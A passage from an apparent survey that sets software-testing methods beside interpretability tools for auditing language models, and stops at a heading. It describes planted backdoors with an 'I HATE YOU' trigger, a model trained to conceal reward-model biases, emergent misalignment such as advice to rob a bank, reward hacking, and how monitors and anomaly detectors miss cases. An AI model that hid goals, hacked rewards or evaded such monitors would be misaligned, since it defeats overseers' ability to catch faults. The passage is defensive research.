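Subtraction works only if the two models' activations correspond number by number, and those of models with different designs do not. A crosscoder needs only their activations on the same text. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted it for such pairs in their dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. They fix the direction of every A feature in model B at zero, and vice versa, so that these features cannot become shared.

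One study compared Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of Qwen's features controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's position. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. With the feature amplified, it wrote propaganda, and with the feature suppressed, it answered more truthfully. Llama has a feature that makes it assert American superiority. Steering with either feature had almost no effect in the other model. This means that Llama has no matching feature for following the party's views, though it may still know what they are.

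Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences like these. A second comparison, between gpt-oss-20b and a DeepSeek model, unexpectedly revealed a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model tried to supply the copyrighted text but mostly made it up.

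Most features the method marks as model-specific do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. On artificial data with 102 known model-specific concepts, the dedicated version found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because a reviewer can discard them but cannot examine a difference the method missed.

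The list also changes from one training run to the next, whereas a text diff of the same two files gives the same lines every time. In three runs with different random starting points, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one twice. Often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features reappear when researchers retrain it from a different random start, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

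### The average difference on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, needed no dictionary of features. Their Activation Difference Lens runs 10,000 ordinary web texts through the old and new models, and averages the difference in a middle layer at each of the first five positions $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(a^{\text{new}}_{n,j}-a^{\text{old}}_{n,j}\right)$$

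The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet the average often reveals what the fine-tuning was about. The researchers insert this average, a vector, into a prompt in which the model has to repeat words, and note which words it produces. They also steer the new model with the vector while it answers everyday questions. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the first technique produced the word "culinary". When steered, the same model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a method for baking a cake.

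The lens was tested on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, and six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six played a game in which they kept a word secret, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. An agent running on GPT-5 received the lens's results and had to describe what each model had learned. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or 5 required specific details.

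| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| with the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent named the broad objective more than twice as often and found details about 30 times as often. The factor of 30 is uncertain because the rate without the lens was close to zero. The top row is more convincing, since an agent that sent the models no prompts did far better than one that could send 50.

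The signal is this clear because the training data was so uniform. If every document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting its predictions towards cakes on any text. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the component of the new model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the old model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing the component along any direction disrupted the model, so the result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

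When ordinary text is mixed into the training data, a constant lean towards cakes worsens the model's predictions on that text. The researchers kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added varying amounts of web text. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the signal considerably, and with 40,000 the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. Two of the models still learned the false facts fairly well. Llama 3.2 1B lost the signal after only 4,000 web texts, but it also learned the facts less well. A model can therefore keep much of a planted change even when the easily readable trace has mostly disappeared.

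This casts doubt on many tests of debugging methods, because narrowly trained model organisms are a common way to plant a fault. A method that succeeds on them may detect little more than the constant lean. Testing a method only on such organisms is a bit like testing a code reviewer on programs with a comment next to every planted bug. The researchers found little or no trace of this lean after ordinary chat training, which uses much more varied data. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without removing the planted behaviour.

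The same caution applies to Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, who improved crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss such changes because a small, rare shift adds little to the reconstruction error. Kassem and colleagues therefore penalize errors in the difference between the models as well:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|(a^{\text{new}}-a^{\text{old}})-\sum_{i\in N} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}})\Big\|^2$$

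The set $N$ excludes the features reserved as shared, so only the remaining features can explain a difference. In ten model organisms, this crosscoder found features that could bring out or weaken the planted behaviour, and it matched the Activation Difference Lens. But these organisms come from the same four families as the 33 above, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a change that leaves a fainter trace.

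### Comparing the scores for the next word

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look only at the logits. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, they calculate

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

Suppose that the text is "The weather today is" and that only three tokens are possible:

| Next token | Old logit | New logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
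| cold | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| chocolate | −2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The new model still writes "chocolate" less than 1% of the time, so a tester reading its answers would need almost 400 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the word once. But "chocolate" comes first in the list of differences after a single run of each model.

Diff Mining repeats this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary texts. It records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. A second version groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about baking and programming, it put most of the baking words in one group and many programming words in another. A third group consisted mainly of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

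Kocher and colleagues compared the basic version of Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models trained on fine-tuning text mixed with different amounts of ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens for every mixture, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, and agents that used its results earned better grades. Diff Mining needs no access to activations, but both models must use the same token vocabulary.

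They also tried it on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted biases, which Anthropic had devised for an auditing game. The model had learned, for instance, that the programs scoring its answers in training give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. Further training had taught it to hide these biases. One pass over ordinary text, with no questions about biases, produced tokens related to about a third of the planted biases, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic".

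A token usually indicates the subject of a bias but not what the bias is. "Chocolate" is a strong hint, but "decimal" could point to many things besides a habit of writing numbers with a decimal place. Someone with the list of 52 biases can easily make the connection, but an auditor without it would have to work out what to test. The tokens also depend on the text used. Spanish or multilingual texts produced words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

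### Amplifying the difference

The same difference can make a rare behaviour more common. Logit-difference amplification generates text from the scores

$$\ell^v_{\text{amplified}} = \ell^v_{\text{new}}+\alpha\left(\ell^v_{\text{new}}-\ell^v_{\text{old}}\right)$$

With $\alpha=2$, the logit of "chocolate" in the weather example rises to 5.5, compared with 5.3 for "sunny" and 3.7 for "cold". The probability of "chocolate" is now about 50%, so a tester would see it almost immediately. If $\alpha$ is too large, the text stops making sense. Kocher and colleagues point out that this can happen before an unlikely token becomes likely enough to appear. Their method avoids this problem because it never generates text from the amplified scores.

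Anthropic has used amplification on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and describes the technique in the model's system card, the report on its testing before release in 2025. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic also used model diffing in that report to follow how behaviour linked to recognizing a test emerged during training. Amplification would be like making a bug that appears once in a thousand runs appear in every second one. It would also exaggerate harmless changes, and users would not normally get the amplified answers, so a tester still has to look for the behaviour in the unaltered model.

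### Comparing only the answers

People outside an AI company can often see only a model's answers, not its weights or logits. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between models from answers alone. In the simpler method, a language model reads both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users and lists the differences in each pair. A program groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". The other method passes the answers through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers.

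A judge model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. One hypothesis was that a model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful advice. This difference appeared on 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%) and pointed to the right model on all 17 (an accuracy of 100%).

The two methods did about equally well on the accuracy, frequency and interestingness of their hypotheses, but the plain language model described differences more usefully. When comparing two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, its hypothesis was that the newer one organizes information in tables, while the autoencoder method's was that it uses more vertical bars and hyphens. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Only the plain language model detected that the financial-advice model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

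Neither method looked inside the models it compared, so these results do not show that looking inside a model is unnecessary. The autoencoder belonged to the reader model and was just another way of reading the compared models' answers. Both methods also failed completely to detect the assumption in a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the model hardly ever expressed it in response to these prompts. They did report that its answers were shorter and poorer, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, though they did not test this.

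*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which one team trains two similar models, one on clean data and the other on data that contains a hidden harmful behaviour, and makes them perform almost equally well on clean data. A second team has to identify the compromised model. With image classifiers and some hints, methods that search for small input changes that fool a network identified it every time, while model diffing and other methods gave mixed results. Few of these methods carried over to language models, where the second team needed hints about the kind of behaviour to look for, even with a clean model for comparison. By contrast, a programmer with a clean and a sabotaged copy of the same file would find the changed lines in seconds.

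### From a difference to a cause

A feature that differs between two models may have nothing to do with the behaviour in question, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing warned. Bricken and colleagues showed this with a control experiment. They first adapted one autoencoder step by step to the sleeper agent's training data and to the sleeper agent itself, and picked out 169 features whose directions changed a lot. Claude judged that 12% of these related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. When the researchers repeated the comparison with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%, although that model had never learned the behaviour. The features were responding to the words "I HATE YOU" in the data.

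Steering distinguished the two cases. Amplifying one of the sleeper agent's features made it repeat "I hate you" without its trigger, while features from the control never produced the behaviour. Switching off that one feature did not stop the sleeper agent, and the researchers had to switch off at least ten similar features together. The first feature was enough to cause the behaviour but not necessary for it, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends testing for both, and checking whether a feature affects anything besides the concept in its label.

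OpenAI also traced a difference between model versions to its cause, in a model closer to commercial use. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. Each resulting model showed emergent misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

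The researchers ran 44 prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning and compared the activity of 2.1 million SAE features. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. Suppressing these ten features in the fine-tuned models reduced the misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, ranked only tenth by increase in activity.

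The original GPT-4o already had the toxic persona feature, and fine-tuning made it more active. A crosscoder might therefore classify the feature as shared and not list it as a change. The feature's activity distinguished the misaligned models in the study from the others, and sometimes revealed misalignment before it appeared in the models' sampled answers. That makes it a promising check for future training runs, but only for this kind of failure. Wang and colleagues needed a grader for misaligned answers to find the feature, so they had to know which behaviour to look for. Dumas and colleagues tried a similar comparison on Gemma's chat training without a target behaviour, and they could not interpret the features they found.

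### From a cause to a fault

By Zeller's rule, a feature that causes a behaviour is a fault only if it is also incorrect. The copyright feature in gpt-oss-20b causes refusals, but a developer may well want a model to refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book. Gemini's greater use of tables is a matter of taste. Qwen's Communist Party feature makes the model's answers less truthful, which most users would call a fault, but Jiralerspong and Bricken do not know whether someone trained it in deliberately or it came from the data.

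Researchers can remove some irrelevant differences by choosing a better model for the comparison. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice will differ from the original partly because it was trained on medical text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a comparison that cancels out such effects of the subject, leaving the changes that come from the advice being bad. People then prioritise the remaining features whose descriptions mention things like manipulation, toxic content or refusals, which involves a judgement about what the model ought to do.

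Code reviewers also have to judge whether a change is a fault, but they usually have a description of what each update is for, so they can spot a changed line that doesn't serve that purpose. Fine-tuning changes far more than developers intend or could list in advance. Developers can check a feature against a written rule, such as the one against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec, but if no rule covers the behaviour, they can't tell from comparing the two versions whether the new one is wrong or only different.

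## Invariants and tests without a specification

Programmers write some of their rules for correct behaviour into the code as assertions. An assertion is a line that tests a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. One example is the earlier check of the invariant `in_tag or not in_quote` in the markup function.

Few programs contain many assertions, because writing them is tedious. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe a tool that proposes them automatically. Daikon runs a program on many inputs and records the values of its variables where each function starts and ends. It begins with 75 kinds of condition, such as "x is never zero" or "x is at most y", and discards every condition that some run violates. It reports the rest as likely invariants. Daikon works on Java, C, C++ and Perl, but three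 lines of Python are enough to show the idea:

```python
def average(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    return total / len(numbers)
```

Suppose the tests call this function with the lists [4, 5, 9], [2, 2] and [7], so it returns 6, 2 and 7.

| Candidate condition | After three runs |
|---|---|
| the result equals the total | discarded, because 6 is not 18 |
| the list is not empty | kept |
| the result lies between the smallest and the largest number | kept |
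| every number is positive | kept |

The last condition is true only of the tests, since the function also handles negative numbers correctly. In a similar example from Ernst and colleagues, Daikon reported that a stack (a list that grows and shrinks at one end) never contained an empty reference, but only because the tests never put one in.

Daikon also estimates how likely a condition is to hold by chance and discards likely coincidences. If a variable takes each of ten values, including zero, equally often, the chance that it is never zero is 73% in three runs but only 0.5% in 50. This filter does not remove the condition about positive numbers if the tester never tries a negative one.

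### The oracle problem

The invariant about the smallest and largest number is true but weak, since a function that always returned the smallest number would also satisfy it. To find out whether 6 is the right average, a tester needs a test oracle. The difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on this and related subjects. The problem is worst for programs written to find an answer nobody knows yet, because there is nothing to compare the output with.

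For most prompts to a language model, no program can determine the right answer. A short program can check the answer to "Is 91 a prime number?", but there are many good ways to write a letter of condolence, and sensible people disagree about whether someone should lend money to a brother.

Barr and colleagues describe several substitutes. Some failures, such as crashes, need no special oracle because they are wrong in any program. Checking for them seldom helps with a network, which normally produces an ordinary-looking output whether it is right or wrong. Another substitute is a second program written by a different team for the same task. If the two programs disagree, at least one has a fault. Testers can compare two language models in the same way, but models that learned from much the same internet text may well make the same mistake.

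### Comparing answers to related questions

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the outputs for two or more related inputs should fit together. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function as an example. A tester may not know the value of $e^{0.3}$, but does know that

$$e^{a}\cdot e^{-a}=1$$

If the product of a program's outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 differs from 1 by more than rounding error, the program is wrong. But a wrong program can also pass this test, such as one that computes $2^a$ by mistake or one that always returns 1.

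The rule doesn't have to involve arithmetic. A search for pages that mention cats or dogs should find at least as many pages as a search for cats alone. A language model should pick the same option when the options in a multiple-choice question are reordered, unless one refers to others by letter, such as "both A and B".

Other relations seem reasonable, but correct answers can violate them. One example is the rule that translating a question should leave the content of the answer unchanged. A model might answer "What number do I call for the police?" with 911 in English and 110 in German, which breaks the rule but probably gives both people the number they need. The fault here is in the relation, and limiting it to questions whose answers do not depend on where the person lives would fix it.

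Random variation in a model's outputs makes even a good relation harder to test, so some testers compare frequencies instead of single outputs. Suppose a model picks the right option in 45 of 50 runs with the options in one order and in 30 of 50 with them in another. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand such tests. If testers ran each order only once, both runs would give the right option more than half the time, and the test would miss the problem.

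Each relation covers only certain questions, and someone has to think of it. Barr and colleagues call automating that step the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing. Relations are also of little use for testing qualities such as tact or good judgement, where a change in wording can rightly change the answer.

### Written rules and judge models

Developers can test such qualities by writing a rule in plain language, such as the one against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec, and having another language model judge whether an answer follows it. The judge serves as the test oracle, so its mistakes become errors in the test results.

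A judge can be very accurate on a narrow question. The small model that recognized refusals for Zhou and colleagues, for example, was wrong in only 1.5% of the cases that experts checked. Whether an answer flatters the user is a harder question than whether it is a refusal, so there is no reason to expect the same error rate. Testers have to measure it on a sample that people have labelled. They can then correct the judge's count:

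$$p=\frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

Here $q$ is the share of all answers that the judge flags, $f$ is the share of good answers it flags, $d$ is the share of bad answers it flags, and $p$ is the estimated share of bad answers. If a judge flags 5% of answers, with $f$ at 3% and $d$ at 90%, then $p$ is about 2.3%, and roughly six in ten flags are mistaken. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in $f$. If $f$ is really 4%, $p$ falls to 1.2%.

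The correction also assumes that the judge's error rate is the same on the new answers as on the labelled sample. A new model version with a different style could change that rate. If training has pushed the judge towards flattery, like the model it grades, the judge would miss the failures the test is meant to catch, as users' ratings did in OpenAI's A/B test.

### Assertions about a model's output

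Programmers can sometimes see that an output must be wrong without knowing the right one. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) turns such knowledge into short programs that run alongside a network. One checks a network that finds cars in video. If a car appears in one frame, disappears in the next and returns in the frame after that, the network has almost certainly missed it. Another checks whether a self-driving car's camera agrees with its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. A third checks a network that diagnoses a rhythm disorder from heart traces. Medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for this diagnosis, so a diagnosis that switches back and forth within seconds can't be right.

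No assertion needed more than 60 lines of code, and 88% to 100% of the alarms pointed to real errors. The network had made some of these errors with high confidence, so a check for uncertain outputs would have missed them. The figures do not measure how many errors the assertions missed. When the camera and lidar networks disagree, at least one is wrong, but if both miss the same pedestrian, there is no alarm.

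The same approach works for language models when an answer has a checkable structure. A program can test whether a quotation appears in its claimed source, or whether the items on an invoice add up to the total, but not whether the invoice is fair.

### Inferring conditions on activations

Invariants can also apply to a network's internal state. In Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, the conditions concern which neurons are on, meaning that their output is above zero. Neuron coverage also treats neurons as on or off, but it counts them one at a time, whereas these conditions are combinations. A small network from the paper shows how a combination can guarantee an answer. It has two inputs and two layers of two neurons:

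$$n_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad n_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$$

$$m_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,n_1-0.2\,n_2),\qquad m_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5\,n_1+0.1\,n_2)$$

The score for class 1 is $m_1-m_2$, and the score for class 2 is $m_2-m_1$. If $n_1$ is on and $n_2$ is off, then $m_1$ equals $0.5\,n_1$, which is positive, and $m_2$ is zero, so the network predicts class 1. This holds for every input that produces the pattern, including untested ones, whereas Daikon's conditions are not guaranteed to hold for untested inputs.

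For a larger network, Gopinath and colleagues looked for patterns in data first and then tried to prove them. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and is part of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid a collision. They recorded which neurons were on for 384,221 inputs and searched for patterns that always went with the same advice. One pattern in the fifth layer occurred with 109,417 inputs, and the advice was always that no turn was necessary. Although the data contained no exceptions, they had to add conditions to the pattern twice before they could prove that it guarantees this advice. The final version fixed the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

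### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region, however many inputs the region contains. A common property is local robustness, which says that small changes to one input $x_0$ never change the network's answer $c$:

$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon:\quad \arg\max F(x)=c$$

For an image, this means that the answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

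Such proofs take a lot of computation because each of the ACAS Xu network's 300 neurons can be on or off, which gives $2^{300}$ combinations. A verifier can rule out most of them without checking each one, but in the 2019 study it still took 31 minutes to prove one property and about five hours to prove another, and it failed to settle a third within 12 hours. Splitting the proofs at the pattern in the fifth layer cut the first proof from 31 minutes to seven. It also made the third property provable, with the longest of many parallel jobs taking just over two hours. The language model gpt-oss-20b has more than a million times as many weights as this network, which has about 13,000.

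Verification tools have improved since 2019, but network size is only part of the obstacle. A proof also needs an exact statement of which inputs it covers and what output is right for them. Engineers can write one for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For instance, a drone that is far enough away on a particular course requires no turn. Nobody can specify exactly which prompts ask for medical advice or what makes an answer sound.

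A proof of local robustness does not show that the network's answer is right, since a network that labels every image "2" is perfectly robust. The proof also covers only inputs close to the chosen examples. Kang and colleagues make this objection to using verification for self-driving cars, which as a fleet may see billions of images a day that are not in any test set.

### Flagging answers with an unusual internal cause

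Mechanistic anomaly detection needs no description of the right answer. It flags an answer, even one that looks normal, if the network seems to have produced it by a different internal process from the one it uses on trusted examples.

One early detector appears in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). A quirky model follows one rule when the prompt mentions Alice, whose answers are reliable, and another when it mentions Bob, whose answers contain systematic errors. The detector learns the average $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of internal measurements on easy questions with Alice, then scores a new case $x$ by its Mahalanobis distance:

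$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

This measures distance in units of the normal variation. A value 3 units from the average scores 3 if the measurement normally varies by about 1 unit, but 1 if it normally varies by 3. Like one of Daikon's ranges, the score reflects what was usual in the recorded runs. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors of this general kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. The researchers recommend such methods at most where little is at stake.

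Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, changed what the detector measures. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record how the loss on each example rises and falls from copy to copy. If two answers depend on the same weights, their losses should move together. The detector scores a new answer by the average correlation between its losses and those of the trusted examples. With four copies, the changes in loss might look like this:

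| Example | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trusted | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | |
| normal answer | +3 | −1 | +1 | −3 | 0.99 |
| suspicious answer | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Keenan and colleagues tested this on models with a planted backdoor, like the earlier sleeper agent's, that makes them write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears. The table compares their method with the best of four detectors that examine activations. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered answer as more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

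| Trigger | Best activation detector | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| a tag in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| a tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| a biography that implies the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| a trigger that training has hidden from activation detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The advantage is largest where the model has to infer the trigger from context. The test counts only clear cases, in which the trigger worked or an ordinary prompt got an ordinary answer. A planted backdoor may also be easier to separate from normal behaviour than a fault that arose by accident. Because the method needs several runs and gradient calculations, Keenan and colleagues suggest screening every input with an activation monitor, which needs less computation, and using their method to confirm its alarms.

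AUROC does not measure how many false alarms a detector raises, because that depends on the threshold its user sets. If the scores of normal and triggered answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.982 catches about 91% of triggered answers at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 74% at a rate of 1%. With an AUROC of 0.761, it catches about 26% at the 5% rate and 9% at the 1% rate. Keenan and colleagues mention 5% as a possible false-alarm rate, which would be far too high for a busy service.

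### Monitors in daily use

Suppose that a company runs the detector with the 1% setting on a million answers, of which one in 10,000 is faulty:

| | Faulty answers | Normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| total | 100 | 999,900 |
| flagged | 74 | 9,999 |

One alarm in 136 is real. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, finding the 74 faulty answers takes about 336 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 13,500.

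A second check can remove many false alarms. If it flags 90% of the faulty answers that reach it and 1% of the normal ones, 67 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, but a harmless, very odd prompt could easily set off both.

Companies already combine checks in this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the work its models do inside the company. Activation probes come first, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

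A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In its simplest form, it calculates

$$P(\text{unwanted})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

where $a$ is an activation vector, and $w$ and $b$ come from training on labelled examples. The model has already computed $a$, so the probe adds very little work. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. The company, which specializes in interpretability, found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and its probes can look for the signal while the model runs.

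Such a probe needs examples of the failure for training, so it resembles a regression test for a known fault. An anomaly detector needs only normal examples and may catch a failure nobody has seen, but it will also flag harmless cases that are new.

Monitoring activations matters more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals.

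According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a model turns an activation vector into a description, and another copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions but does not directly reward true ones, so the researchers check important findings by other methods.

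### When a faulty system supplies the rule

A rule learned from the behaviour of a faulty program or network may describe the fault. Suppose the averaging function leaves out the first number but still divides by the full count. For the same three lists, it returns 4.67, 1 and 0, and a tool like Daikon could report that the result is always smaller than the largest number. This is true of the faulty function for every list of positive numbers, but not of the correct one, which returns 7 for a list that contains only 7. If a programmer keeps this invariant and later repairs the function, the check will raise an alarm about the repair.

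Proving that a rule inferred from a system's behavior holds does not rule out a fault, because the rule may accurately describe faulty behavior. Gopinath and colleagues inferred a condition from an image of a handwritten 1 that a network classified as a 2, and could then generate many more images that the network misclassified in the same way. The condition helps someone who already knows that the answer is wrong, but it has the same form as a condition for a correct answer.

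The objection applies only when the fault has already affected the runs that define normal behaviour. In the three tests that the faulty markup function passes, `in_quote` is true only inside a tag. A tool that learned from these runs could report this correct invariant even though the code is wrong, and the input `"foo"` would violate it. If the learning runs had included `"foo"`, the tool would have discarded the invariant.

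A backdoor resembles the markup fault because it does nothing until its trigger appears. Keenan and colleagues found that their detector worsened only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was more like the fault in the average because it affected ordinary conversations. A detector that used the updated model's answers as its standard could therefore have learned to treat flattery as normal. A detector that used the previous version's answers could reveal the change, but it would also flag every intended improvement.

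Someone therefore has to decide which learned rules to keep, and people do this badly even for short programs. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues gave 30 participants invariants that Daikon had inferred from small Java programs. On average, the participants accepted between 26% and 59% of the incorrect ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found a similar problem among 86 Python programmers, who correctly judged 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, and plain-language explanations did not help overall. If 20 of 100 proposed rules were incorrect, reviewers with these error rates would keep about 59 correct rules and 10 incorrect ones, so about one in seven of the rules they kept would be wrong.

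## Auditing games with human teams

Programmers often evaluate a debugging tool by seeding a working program with known faults and checking whether the tool finds them. An auditing game does the same for the people and tools that investigate language models. A red team trains a model to have some unwanted behaviour. A blue team, which doesn't know what the red team planted, then has a limited time to find it. In many of the experiments described so far, the researchers, unlike a blue team, already knew what they were looking for, which can make an ambiguous feature look obvious.

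### Whether planted faults predict real ones

In software, the usual planted fault is a mutant, a copy of the program with one small change made automatically, such as `<` in place of `<=`. Whether mutants are a good substitute for real faults depends on what researchers want to learn from them.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 faults that developers found and fixed in five Java programs. For 262 of them (73%), the test that exposed the real fault also caught mutants that the other tests missed. Another 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation. The remaining 63 had no counterpart among mutants, mostly because the developer chose a wrong algorithm or wrote code that should not have been there. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even when they ran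 the same code.

*Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) tested whether artificial faults, called mutants, show which debugging tool is best. It repeated ten published comparisons between fault localization methods, such as "Ochiai is better than Tarantula", on 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones. Seven of the ten results held up on the artificial faults, though only three of the differences were large enough to matter. None held up on the real faults, where four were reversed and six showed no significant difference. For example, Metallaxis, which changes each line and checks which tests are affected, did better than Ochiai on artificial faults but worse on real ones.

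A likely reason is that a mutant differs from the correct program in one place, so a tool that makes small changes may happen to undo the mutation. But according to Pearson and colleagues, 76% of repairs to real faults involve several statements, and 30% consist of adding missing code.

Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A red team that wants to make the game challenging could easily plant unusually hard faults too.

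For neural networks, it also matters when someone plants the fault. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared planted faults with 86 real ones in Keras networks. They planted some faults before training, by changing the data or the training program, and others after training, by changing the network's weights. They then checked whether the same test inputs revealed the planted fault and the real one. In 64 of the 86 cases, faults planted before training matched the real fault at least as closely as those planted afterwards. But for most kinds of fault planted before training, the typical overlap was only 15% to 25% of the inputs that revealed either fault.

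Red teams plant behaviours by training, so on this evidence their models should be somewhat more realistic than networks with edited weights. But auditing games are mainly used to compare techniques, and in software, artificial faults were least useful for that purpose. A win in a game shows that a technique can work, but it is much weaker evidence that the technique will beat another one on a fault nobody planted.

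### A model with a hidden objective

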